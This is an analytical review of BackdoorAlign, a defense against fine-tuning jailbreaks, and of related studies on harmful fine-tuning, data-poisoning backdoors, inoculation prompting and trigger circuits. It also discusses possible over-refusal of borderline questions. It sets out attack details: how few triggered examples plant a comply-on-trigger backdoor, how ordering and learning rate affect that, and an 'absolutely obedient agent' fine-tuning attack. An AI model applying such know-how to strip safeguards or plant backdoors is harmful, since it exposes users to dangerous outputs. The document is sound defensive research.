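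The test also doesn't settle why the prefix works. Wang and colleagues think the model learned to connect the prefix with refusing. Another possibility is that the harmful training mainly affects inputs that look like the customer's data, so putting any sufficiently different text before the query restores the original behavior. The third row of the table counts against a simple version of that idea, because an unfamiliar prefix had no effect on the model trained with plain refusals. But experiments with other prompts show that the idea is partly right.

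### Changing the prompt without adding refusals

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, studied fine-tuning by customers who mean no harm. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using several prompt templates (the fixed text around each user message). One template contained Meta's recommended safety prompt for Llama 2, and a plain one contained no safety instructions. They then tested each model with each template on DirectHarm4, 400 harmful requests they wrote for the study. Their ASR is stricter than Wang and colleagues' because it counts only answers that received GPT-4's worst grade.

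When Lyu and colleagues used the safety prompt in both training and testing, the ASR rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 18.08% after it. When they added the prompt only in testing, a strategy they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", the ASR was 1.08%. Accuracy on the math problems was 30.0% with this strategy and 33.5% with the prompt in both training and testing, compared with 6.5% for the original model under the safety prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern, with an ASR of 27.00% when the prompt was in both and 4.50% when it was only in testing.

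The training data contained no refusals, with or without a prefix. In terms of the toy model, the math examples changed the model's behavior under the plain template and left its behavior under the safety prompt mostly unchanged. The safety prompt's wording and the model's earlier training had already connected the prompt with refusing, so eleven examples weren't needed to make that connection.

Using a different template isn't enough to keep a model safe. A model trained on the plain template had an ASR of 11.00% under that template and 20.50% under an Alpaca-style template that was new to it. When Lyu and colleagues trained with one safety prompt and tested with another, the loss of safety was still noticeable. So it seems that the prompt has to be absent from the customer's data and the model must already connect it with refusing. A string of random tokens meets only the first condition,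 which would explain why Wang and colleagues' prefix did nothing for the model that had never trained with it. The eleven safety examples teach the model to connect the prefix with refusing.

If this is right, a readable safety prompt should make a better hidden prefix than random tokens, since it already has a useful meaning. Wang and colleagues found that random tokens did better, by ten or eleven answers out of 275. Llama 2's default prompt may have done worse because it opens with almost the same words as the system prompt in the harmful examples, so the harmful training may have affected it too. That can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4's safety prompt opens differently and did no better. The gap may also be too small to need an explanation.

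Lyu and colleagues also tested plain refusals by adding 2,483 harmful questions with safe answers to the math data, far more safety examples than Wang and colleagues used. Under the plain template, this lowered the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 0.25%. But the safety examples resembled the test questions, so Lyu and colleagues built a harder test of 100 requests that each read like a math problem until a harmful ending. The original model complied with 4 of these. After fine-tuning on the math data alone it complied with 22, and with the safety examples added it complied with 14. Switching to the safety prompt at test time lowered the number to 5 without the safety examples and 4 with them.

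The comparison of eleven safety examples with three hundred used test questions from the same benchmark as the safety examples, and plain refusals work best on such questions. If the hidden prefix works partly as Lyu and colleagues' safety prompt does, by giving the model a context that doesn't appear in the customer's data, its advantage could be larger on unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues did not test this. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model can combine a skill learned under one template with the safety constraints of another, but they say the mechanisms are not yet well understood.

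### Labelling part of the training data

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the toy model on a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French, and tested it on general questions. When neither half was labeled, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, close to the even split that a single probability would give.

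They then put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the Spanish half only. The model reliably answered in French when tested without that prompt. When they labelled the French half instead, it answered in Spanish. The two halves no longer competed because the label explained the language of one of them. BackdoorAlign labels its safety examples in the same way, with a prefix. Tan and colleagues remove the label to get the unlabelled behavior, but a provider using BackdoorAlign keeps the prefix to get the labelled behavior.

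It matters that the label in the language experiment describes the behavior it goes with. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model broadly hostile or deceptive, an effect called emergent misalignment. System prompts that described the bad behavior, such as one calling the model malicious, prevented most of the effect, but a meaningless string in the same place did not. They propose that a fitting description makes the training data less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behavior less.

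BackdoorAlign can still use a deliberately meaningless prefix, because it needs something different from its label than inoculation does. Inoculation needs the label to keep a behavior from spreading to unlabelled inputs. BackdoorAlign only needs the behavior to appear when the label is present, and it does the provider no harm if refusals spread further. The 26.18% without the prefix is what one would expect from a label that explains nothing about the refusals and so fails to keep them to prompts with the prefix.

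A meaningless string can still become a trigger if the training data contrast examples that include it with examples that don't. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 insecure code samples marked with a special string and 6,000 secure ones without it. That model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise. BackdoorAlign's data contain the same kind of contrast, but with far fewer examples that include the string.

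Training can also give a phrase a meaning it didn't have. Tan and colleagues first taught the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish, each preceded by one of the two phrases. "You are Bob" was about as effective as a direct instruction at keeping the model from picking up Spanish. "You are Alice" was noticeably less effective at containing the capital letters. So a recently learned association can work like a meaningful prompt, but not dependably, and Tan and colleagues don't explain why the two phrases differed.

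Labelling a behavior doesn't remove it either. Tan and colleagues could still bring out the contained traits fairly easily with other system prompts. To their surprise, even a prompt saying that the model writes secure code worked. This is consistent with the removal test, in which the harmful behavior remained without the prefix.

### How the number of examples grows with the dataset

The standard test mixed eleven safety examples with a hundred harmful ones. Customers often upload much more data, so it matters whether the number of safety examples needed grows in proportion. The best evidence comes from research on attacks. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the models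 to produce gibberish after a trigger.

Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

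Souly and colleagues then ran a fine-tuning experiment that is nearly the reverse of BackdoorAlign. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a three-word trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The data combined harmless instructions with harmful questions, half of which had the trigger and a compliant answer, and half of which had no trigger and a refusal. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of triggered examples rather than their share of the data. A formula fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 triggered examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so these numbers are only a guide to how slowly the required number grows with dataset size.

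This supports the toy model's claim that proportions don't matter when there is a trigger. It suggests that a provider might not need to increase eleven prefixed examples to eleven hundred when a customer uploads a hundred times as much data. But this is evidence by analogy, because Souly and colleagues always used as many untriggered refusals as triggered answers. They never tested eleven examples against a much larger group of directly opposing ones, and most of their added data was harmless and unrelated to refusing.

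When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, they needed 50 to 90 triggered examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. That is more than BackdoorAlign's eleven, which fits the idea that restoring a model's existing refusal behavior is easier than teaching it to do something it normally wouldn't.

The gap may be smaller than it looks because Souly and colleagues showed each example once, while Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs. Eleven examples seen five times make 55 presentations, which falls within the range for the German trigger. Repeating an example has less effect than adding a new one, but it still has some, so this comparison can't show how much the model's earlier refusals reduced the number of examples needed.

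Three other results from the same experiments bear on how dependable a small number of examples is:

- **Learning rate.** With 1,000 examples, the number that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for the German trigger rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest setting. A provider that trains gently, to protect a model's general abilities, may need more than eleven safety examples.
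- **Order.** Triggered examples worked best when Souly and colleagues spread them evenly through training. When all of them came first, later training on harmless data eventually removed the backdoor. When all of them came last, 100 were enough but 20 were not. A provider would do well to shuffle its safety examples into the customer's data.
- **Batches.** In continued pretraining, packing many triggered examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a trigger.

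Souly and colleagues' data also give reason to doubt the other half of Wang and colleagues' explanation, that an aligned model has no link from harmless questions to refusals. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6 of a hundred questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, so some link existed before any fine-tuning. The model refused 29 after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and 39 when the data also included harmful answers to prompts with a trigger and refusals of prompts without it. Part of the increase therefore had nothing to do with refusals in the data, and a difference of ten answers between two models is not strong evidence. But a prefix tied to refusing would be most likely to cause trouble on borderline questions like these, and the general benchmarks on which Wang and colleagues found little loss contain few of them.

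### Evidence from inside the model

All of this evidence is behavioral. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and Kim examined the models' internals, so their results don't show whether the prefix reconnects the model with its original refusals. An ASR of 3.64% is consistent with a protected model refusing by the same internal mechanism as before, but also with it having learned a new, shallower response that produces similar sentences.

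The closest research on model internals deals with a different behavior, a trigger that makes a model change language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. It found that some of the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that respond to the trigger are also used for ordinary French or German. The paper concludes that triggers exploit mechanisms the model already has, and Wang and colleagues' explanation assumes the same kind of reuse.

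*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) complicates that explanation. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a nine-token Latin trigger, attention heads in the first layers combined the trigger tokens into one signal, which stayed separate from the model's normal representation of French through the middle layers. If the same were true of refusals, the hidden prefix could produce the usual refusals through a different internal path, and "reattach" would be only partly right.

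*LLM Forensics* (2026) split a model's internal activity into many small features and found some that detected a language-switching trigger almost perfectly. Switching those features off rarely stopped the change of language, but other features, in the signal that passes from layer to layer, did control it. Finding the part of a protected model that recognizes the hidden prefix would therefore not show what makes the model refuse.

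These triggers also differ from BackdoorAlign's in how they were introduced. The language-switching studies relied at least in part on triggers that developers had planted during pretraining, when the model was still learning language, while BackdoorAlign introduces its hidden prefix with eleven examples during fine-tuning, at the end of training.

A direct test would put the same harmful questions to the original model, the protected model with the prefix, and the protected model without it. If the original refusals had survived, the internal features that make the original model refuse should be active again when the prefix is present, and switching them off should make the protected model comply. If the model still refused with those features off, it would have learned a second way of refusing from the eleven examples, and there would be less reason to expect its refusals to cover everything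 the original ones did.

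## What the original experiments measured

Wang and colleagues acted as both attacker and provider. They fine-tuned two 2023 models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 100 harmful examples, with and without a defense, and then asked each fine-tuned model the same 275 harmful questions.

The harmful examples came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers from a model. The 275 test questions consist of 25 from each of eleven categories of harm. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned with the default settings of its official code, and GPT-3.5 Turbo with OpenAI's standard learning rate. Both defenses used eleven safety examples, so they differ only in the hidden prefix.

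### Results under the standard attack

| Model and defense | ASR | Answers without a refusal phrase, of 275 | Harmfulness score (1–5) | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat** | | | | | | |
| No attack | 3.27% | 9 | 1.11 | 51.19% | 45.81% | 7.16 |
| Attack, no defense | 94.91% | 261 | 4.68 | 51.11% | 44.32% | 6.02 |
| Attack, plain safety mixing | 34.91% | 96 | 2.49 | 50.68% | 45.30% | 6.32 |
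| Attack, BackdoorAlign | 3.64% | 10 | 1.22 | 51.88% | 45.21% | 6.25 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | | | | | | |
| No attack | 5.45% | 15 | 1.25 | 82.49% | 67.87% | 8.56 |
| Attack, no defense | 75.64% | 208 | 4.86 | 69.77% | 66.18% | 8.38 |
| Attack, plain safety mixing | 60.00% | 165 | 4.55 | 70.88% | 66.51% | 8.22 |
| Attack, BackdoorAlign | 14.91% | 41 | 1.73 | 69.17% | 66.37% | 8.46 |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the protected model failed to refuse 10 of 275 questions and the original model failed to refuse 9, a difference too small to show that either is safer. The 95% confidence interval for 10 failures in 275 is about 2% to 6.6%, and it accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training. With plain mixing, the model answered 96 questions, compared with 10 for BackdoorAlign, and that gap is much too wide for the choice of questions to explain.

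The published tables also don't break down the ten failures by category. If all ten were in one category, the model would have failed on 40% of that category's questions.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were worse. The protected model answered 41 harmful questions, about one in seven, without a refusal phrase, against 15 for the original model. Wang and colleagues write that the method "works even better" on this model because it lowered the ASR from 60.00% to 14.91%, the 75% reduction they highlight in their introduction. But the 60.00% is the rate for plain mixing, which did little here. The comparison with the original model matters more to a provider, and by that standard the protected model's ASR was nearly three times as high.

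The paper doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo kept this weakness, but its set-up suggests some possible reasons. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals for both models, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had to learn another model's refusals instead of keeping its own. One printed example may show this. Asked how to distribute pirated films, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo declined in one sentence, while the protected one declined and then recommended buying from the creators, much as Llama's refusals do. The researchers also chose the prefix and safety examples using Llama-2-7B-Chat, and another model might need different ones.

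### Answers that apologize and comply

After the undefended attack, the two measures of harm ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat in opposite orders. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a lower ASR (75.64% against 94.91%) but a higher harmfulness score (4.86 against 4.68).

One cause is a flaw that Qi and colleagues found in phrase matching, which counts a harmful answer as safe if it contains a phrase on its list. In an example from the paper's appendix, the undefended GPT-3.5 Turbo lists steps for distributing pirated films, then apologizes that it can't help with the part of the question about the dark web.

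The published averages give a lower bound on how common such answers were, assuming both measures used the same 275 answers. The average grade of 4.86 is 0.14 below the maximum of 5. An answer with grade 1, a clear refusal, is 4 below the maximum, so at most 0.14/4, or 3.5%, of the answers can have had grade 1, which is nine answers. At least 58 of the 67 answers that contained a refusal phrase were therefore not refusals in GPT-4's judgment.

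By the same calculation, at most 31 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers after plain mixing could have received grade 1, although 110 contained a refusal phrase. The model failed to decline at least 89% of the time, so its ASR of 60.00% greatly understates the failure rate.

BackdoorAlign's result on GPT-3.5 Turbo also somewhat overstates the defense's effectiveness. If all 41 answers without a refusal phrase had received a 5 and the rest a 1, the average would be 1.60. The reported average is 1.73, so at least nine answers that did contain a refusal phrase received a grade above 1. Some of these may have been only mildly harmful, since a grade of 2 covers answers that give only a warning or general information.

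The phrase list therefore makes both defenses look better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than they were, but it helps plain mixing far more. The ASR understates BackdoorAlign's advantage over plain mixing, and probably also its gap from the original model.

The average of 1.73 also means that at most about 18% of the protected model's answers can have received the worst grade. Qi and colleagues measured that share directly and got 23.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo when they added a hundred plain refusals to a hundred harmful pairs. So eleven prefixed refusals seem to have worked at least as well as a hundred plain ones on this model too. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different safety examples and slightly different test sets.

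### General ability

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models stayed useful with ARC-Challenge, MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam across academic subjects) and MT-Bench, with GPT-3.5 as the grader. The table shows how the attack changed the scores and, separately, how BackdoorAlign then changed them.

| Model and test | Change from the attack alone | Further change with BackdoorAlign |
|---|---|---|
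| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ARC-Challenge | −0.08 points | +0.77 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU | −1.49 points | +0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MT-Bench | −1.14 | +0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ARC-Challenge | −12.72 points | −0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | −1.69 points | +0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MT-Bench | −0.18 | +0.08 |

Nearly all the loss in benchmark performance came from training on harmful examples. The largest drop was almost 13 points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on ARC-Challenge. In the first version of *Mitigating Fine-tuning Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) guessed that the model had forgotten some of its skills because they couldn't control OpenAI's learning rate. BackdoorAlign didn't reverse the loss, but it added little to it.

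After fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost little on the multiple-choice tests but more than a point out of ten on MT-Bench. The defense recovered only a fifth of the MT-Bench loss. In one example, the protected model was asked to describe a vivid and unique character using strong imagery. It wrote two flat sentences, calling the character a "force of nature" and adding that everyone feels happier when they disappear. This loss matters less than the effect on honest customers' tasks, because a customer who uploads a hundred harmful examples has little claim to a good model.

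The multiple-choice tests are also a weak check on whether the hidden prefix makes a model refuse too often. Each question followed five solved examples, which strongly cue the model to answer in the same way. MT-Bench is a better check because the model has to write its own reply to an ordinary request, and the MT-Bench scores show no sign of widespread refusal.

### LoRA instead of full fine-tuning

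Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, which developers often use because it is faster than training all the weights.

| Defense | ASR | Answers without a refusal phrase, of 275 | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.27% | 9 | 51.19% |
| Attack, no defense | 95.27% | 262 | 45.82% |
| Attack, plain safety mixing | 40.36% | 111 | 48.21% |
| Attack, BackdoorAlign | 2.91% | 8 | 46.84% |

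The protection carried over completely to LoRA. This is useful evidence because a defense that depended on changing all the weights would be hard to offer on many services. The attack reduced ability more under LoRA than under full training, lowering the ARC-Challenge score by 5.4 points. Plain mixing recovered 2.4 of those points and BackdoorAlign recovered 1.0. This difference may be noise, and it went the other way in the main experiment.

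### Data that teaches obedience

For the obedient-identity attack, Wang and colleagues built a hundred examples by putting random ordinary requests from Alpaca into a template. The system prompt renames the model as an absolutely obedient agent, and every answer begins with a promise to follow the instruction without adjusting it to the model's own rules.

| Model | ASR, no attack | ASR, attack without defense | ASR, BackdoorAlign | ARC-Challenge, attack without defense | ARC-Challenge, BackdoorAlign |
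|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.27% | 89.45% | 0.36% | 50.68% | 49.32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.45% | 48.72% | 4.7% | 68.23% | 65.24% |

BackdoorAlign left one answer in 275 without a refusal phrase on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 13 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models refused slightly more often than before the attack. The 13 answers on GPT-3.5 Turbo are far fewer than the 41 under the standard attack, probably because the obedience data contain no harmful questions, so the eleven refusals don't have to offset a hundred examples of the model complying with similar requests.

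Wang and colleagues did not report how well safety examples without the prefix worked against this attack, so how much the prefix helped is unknown. It may have helped only modestly, since Qi and colleagues found that plain refusals worked much better against obedience examples than against harmful ones.

The defense also caused its largest measured performance drop here, lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's ARC-Challenge score by 3.0 points beyond the 14.3 points lost to the attack.

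### A customer's task with harmful examples mixed in

Real customers rarely upload only harmful examples, so Wang and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the hundred harmful examples mixed with a thousand from one of two ordinary tasks. One task was to summarize dialogues from SAMSum, a collection of about 16,000 conversations with summaries, all written by linguists. The other was to turn plain English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

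The "task score" in the table is the word overlap between the model's output and a reference answer on 200 test cases, measured by the Rouge-1 F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training data and defense | Summaries: task score | Summaries: ASR | SQL: task score | SQL: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.26 | 3.27% | 0.16 | 3.27% |
| Task data only | 0.48 | 6.55% | 0.95 | 8.73% |
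| Task data and harmful examples, no defense | 0.48 | 72.00% | 0.95 | 55.64% |
| Task data and harmful examples, plain safety mixing | 0.47 | 22.55% | 0.92 | 14.55% |
| Task data and harmful examples, BackdoorAlign | 0.46 | 10.55% | 0.91 | 6.91% |

Without a defense, a customer could get a model that did the task as well as an honestly trained one but also complied with most harmful requests, and a provider that checked only the task score would not detect the harmful behavior.

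BackdoorAlign again defended better than plain mixing, but by less than in the standard test, which used harmful examples alone. In that test, it cut answers without a refusal phrase from plain mixing's 96 to 10, roughly a tenfold reduction. The reduction was only about twofold when the data also included summaries (62 to 29) or SQL (40 to 19). The gap in harmfulness scores also narrowed, from 2.49 for plain mixing against 1.22 for BackdoorAlign in the standard test to 1.97 against 1.39 with summaries and 1.73 against 1.27 with SQL.

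The gap narrowed partly because plain mixing worked better when harmful examples made up only 9% of the customer's data. But BackdoorAlign's result also got worse, from 10 answers to 29 and 19, even though the undefended attack had become weaker. One possible reason is that ordinary task data also weaken refusals. Training on the task alone raised the number of unrefused questions from 9 to 18 for summaries and to 24 for SQL. Another possible reason is that the safety examples were a smaller share of the data. If there were again eleven, they made up only 1% of the mixture, down from 10%. The experiments don't separate these explanations, because no run varied the number of safety examples.

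By this more realistic standard, the protected SQL model was as safe as one trained on clean data (it failed to refuse 19 questions, compared with 24). The protected summarizer was somewhat less safe than one trained on clean data (29 compared with 18).

The protected models did slightly worse on the customer's task than models fine-tuned without the defense, scoring 0.02 lower on summaries and 0.04 lower on SQL. Mixing in safety examples without the prefix lowered scores by 0.01 and 0.03, so most of the drop didn't come from the prefix.

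Word overlap is a lenient way to grade SQL, because a query with one wrong column name or a reversed comparison shares most of its words with the correct query but returns the wrong data. Running the queries would have shown whether a drop from 0.95 to 0.91 reflects a few cosmetic differences or a noticeable number of broken queries. Word overlap is also an imperfect measure of the summaries, though the problem is milder, since a good summary can use different words from the reference.

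### The same tasks without harmful data

Wang and colleagues tested whether BackdoorAlign also prevents accidental loss of refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the thousand task examples plus prefixed safety examples, with no harmful data.

| Training | Summaries: task score | Summaries: ASR | Summaries: ARC-Challenge | SQL: task score | SQL: ASR | SQL: ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
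| Original model | 0.26 | 3.27% | 51.19% | 0.16 | 3.27% | 51.19% |
| Task data only | 0.48 | 6.55% | 53.33% | 0.95 | 8.73% | 53.07% |
| Task data and BackdoorAlign | 0.45 | 0.73% | 53.24% | 0.92 | 0.73% | 51.96% |

An attack success rate (ASR) of 0.73% is two answers out of 275. The protected models refused more of the benchmark prompts than the original model, and they scored 0.03 lower on each task.

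In both preprints of the paper, Wang and colleagues say that they used all 55 questions in the pool for these runs. The conference version omits this number. It is five times the usual eleven and about 5% of the training data. With more safety examples and no harmful ones to counteract them, a very low ASR is unsurprising.

The comparison again leaves out plain mixing, which might have been enough here. In other work, plain refusals worked well on Lyu and colleagues' main test after math training but helped only a little in Qi and colleagues' test on Alpaca. A provider with mostly honest customers would want to know whether it needs a permanent 150-token prefix for them.

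### The test questions and the missing test for excessive refusal

The ASR figures for every attack and task come from the same 275 questions, which are from the same benchmark as the safety examples. The harmful training examples came from elsewhere, so the attack had to generalize to a new source of questions, while the refusals did not. Both defenses had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairly even.

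Because ASR was measured on one set of harmful questions, it falls only when a model refuses more, and a model that refused everything would score 0%. Several protected models scored below the original model, including Llama-2-7B-Chat at 0.36% after the obedience attack and 0.73% after each of the harmless tasks. The safety examples may have corrected some real lapses in the original model. Other failures may have been reasonable answers to borderline questions, because the benchmark includes categories such as political campaigning and financial advice. A model that became more cautious in general would produce the same figures.

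Wang and colleagues did not test questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer, so their results don't show whether the model refuses only harmful requests or anything that sounds dangerous. The model did not refuse ordinary work, since it could not then have scored 0.45 on summarizing dialogues and 0.92 on writing queries. But none of the published numbers apply to a customer who runs a pharmacy helpline or a security help desk, where users ask different kinds of questions.

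## What later independent tests found

The fullest re-test of BackdoorAlign is in the position paper that Li and Kim of North Carolina State University presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, alongside two other methods that use hidden triggers for protection.

With SudoLM, developers train a model to refuse questions on a restricted subject, such as medicine, unless the prompt contains a secret key. With Instructional Fingerprinting, a publisher trains its model to respond to a few secret strings with a fixed phrase (the Japanese word for "hedgehog" in this test), so that the publisher can later show that someone else's model is a modified copy.

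The fingerprints worked every time. They survived further fine-tuning, even after Li and Kim had deleted the least important fifth of the model's weights. But prompts that put a wrong string in similar wording also produced the phrase about half the time or more. SudoLM did worse, with its accuracy on the medical test falling from 93.0% to 71.5% after further fine-tuning on Alpaca. In a finer-grained test, it often blocked legitimate requests. SudoLM has no public code, so Li and Kim wrote their own version, which may partly explain its poor results. For BackdoorAlign they used the original code with minimal changes, so their test is good for checking whether the results repeat but less useful for checking the design choices built into that code.

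### Safety in the re-test

Li and Kim reproduced BackdoorAlign's main result. Under the standard attack, the protected model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.45% and a harmfulness score of 1.23, compared with the 3.64% and 1.22 that Wang and colleagues had reported. The two ASRs differ by five answers out of 275. The undefended model's figures match the original paper's to the second decimal, so Li and Kim may have copied that row instead of repeating the attack.

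Li and Kim also tested the protected model on AdvBench, a separate set of 520 harmful instructions. The ASR was 1.35% (seven answers), compared with 94.04% for the undefended model. (Their table lists the undefended figure under the other benchmark's name, but 94.04% matches 489 of AdvBench's 520 instructions.) This partly fills a gap in the original experiments, which took their safety examples and test questions from the same benchmark. AdvBench is still a fairly easy test because its requests are short and openly harmful.

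On a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defense lowered the attack success rate from 94.7% to 6.9%. Li and Kim caution that Llama 3 models tend to be worse than Llama 2 models at resisting malicious questions, which may limit what the method can restore.

They then continued fine-tuning the protected Llama-2 model on ordinary instructions:

| Stage | ASR | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, with BackdoorAlign | 5.45% | 1.23 |
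| After further fine-tuning on Alpaca | 8.0% | 1.27 |
| After further fine-tuning on Dolly | 7.27% | 1.37 |

The increases amount to seven and five unrefused questions. Li and Kim present this as evidence of persistence, but they added the prefixed safety examples again in the second round. The test therefore shows that a provider can maintain the protection by repeating the procedure, as a provider would. It doesn't show whether the link between prefix and refusal would survive a round without safety examples.

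### BackdoorAlign as a comparison method

Two other papers ran BackdoorAlign as a baseline for their own proposals, and they disagree about whether the prefix is better than plain refusals.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) proposes a defense applied after fine-tuning. It uses the difference in weights between a chat model and its unaligned base model to estimate what safety training changed, then projects the customer's LoRA changes onto that direction in the layers where they depart from it most. For comparison, the paper tested BackdoorAlign with the official prefixed safety examples and plain safety mixing with a public set of safe instructions, adding about ten examples in each case.

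| Model and training data | No defense, ASR | Plain safety mixing | BackdoorAlign | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 1.21% | 7.58% | 3.03% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 harmful examples | 94.85% | 3.64% | 10.91% | 6.36% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 10.30% | 14.55% | 8.79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, same mixture | 20.61% | 8.48% | 10.91% | 10.30% |
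| Gemma, same mixture | 93.33% | 90.61% | 50.00% | 32.42% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 50,000 Alpaca examples | 86.67% | 80.00% | 83.33% | 6.67% |

As a defense, plain refusals had a lower attack success rate than BackdoorAlign in every test on a Llama model. They also had lower harmfulness scores from GPT-4 each time.

In the first row, BackdoorAlign cut the ASR from 95.76% to 7.58%, not far above the 2.91% that Wang and colleagues got with LoRA. Surprisingly, plain mixing left an ASR of only 1.21% here, compared with 40.36% in their LoRA test, although the attacks were nearly equally strong. The most obvious difference between the tests is the refusals. Wang and colleagues used the same eleven with and without the prefix, while *Safe LoRA* took its plain ones from a different source. Its test therefore compares two sets of examples as well as two methods, and can't isolate the effect of the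 prefix.

Plain refusals were also inconsistent, nearly eliminating the harm on Llama-2-7B-Chat but barely reducing it on Gemma. Other tests, including Qi and colleagues' on GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly found that so few refusals gave weak protection against a hundred harmful examples. The Llama results may be good because that set of refusals happened to suit those models. If so, plain refusals could work well for a provider that found the right ones, but it would have to test them on each model.

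*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found the opposite ranking for harmful training data. It studies whether refusals wear off faster when the customer's data resemble the original safety training data. To control the safety training, the paper started from the Llama-2-7B base model and trained it to follow instructions on 52,000 conversations, adding up to about 7,700 harmful prompts paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses. A moderation model then judged whether each test answer was unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from the version trained on all the safety data. Before any customer fine-tuning, that share was 3.33%.

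| Customer's data | No defense, unsafe answers | Plain safety mixing | BackdoorAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 64.00% | 44.33% | 27.33% |
| 100 harmless questions that ask for lists | 69.67% | 60.67% | 53.67% |
| Alpaca | 32.33% | 21.67% | 3.67% |
| SAMSum summaries | 29.67% | 2.67% | 2.00% |

BackdoorAlign was the better defense in all four tests, but in two of them it fell far short of restoring the original safety. The second row is the most worrying for a provider. The training data there were a hundred harmless Alpaca questions in list format, chosen because such uniform data quickly weaken refusals. An honest customer could upload something similar, and more than half the answers were still unsafe with ten prefixed safety examples added.

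The homemade safety training may be part of the reason, since it was much simpler than Meta's for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The 27.33% here and the 3.64% in the original paper are also not directly comparable, because scoring answers with a moderation model differs from checking them against a list of refusal phrases.

### How many examples a large dataset needs

The Alpaca tests in these two papers bear on whether a provider must add more safety examples when a customer uploads more data. In *Safe LoRA*, about ten prefixed examples among 50,000 barely changed the attack success rate. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, prefixed examples made up 1% of the data, or about 520 examples, and unsafe answers fell from 32.33% to 3.67%. With three times as many plain refusal examples instead, 21.67% of answers were still unsafe.

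Ten safety examples seem to be too few for a dataset of that size and 520 seem to be enough, but no number in between was tested. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number needed grows slowly with dataset size, because that number could still start above ten.

The 83.33% in *Safe LoRA* also overstates the danger. GPT-4's harmfulness scores averaged 2.56 across all the answers. Even if every answer with a refusal phrase got the lowest score, the others averaged less than 3, so many of them can't have been fully harmful. But the average was 2.25 with no defense, so by this measure BackdoorAlign made the model slightly more harmful.

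These results are hard to reconcile with Li and Kim's 8.0% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Their model had learned the prefix before any training on Alpaca, and they don't report how much of the dataset they used or for how many epochs. If that second round of training was short, it would explain the difference.

### Models without earlier safety training

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* also comes close to testing the prediction that BackdoorAlign needs more examples on a model without safety training. One version of its model was trained only to follow instructions, and it gave unsafe answers to 63.33% of the test questions before any customer fine-tuning.

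| Customer's data | Unsafe answers with BackdoorAlign, no earlier safety training | With earlier safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 24.67% | 27.33% |
| 100 harmless list questions | 14.00% | 53.67% |
| Alpaca | 26.00% | 3.67% |
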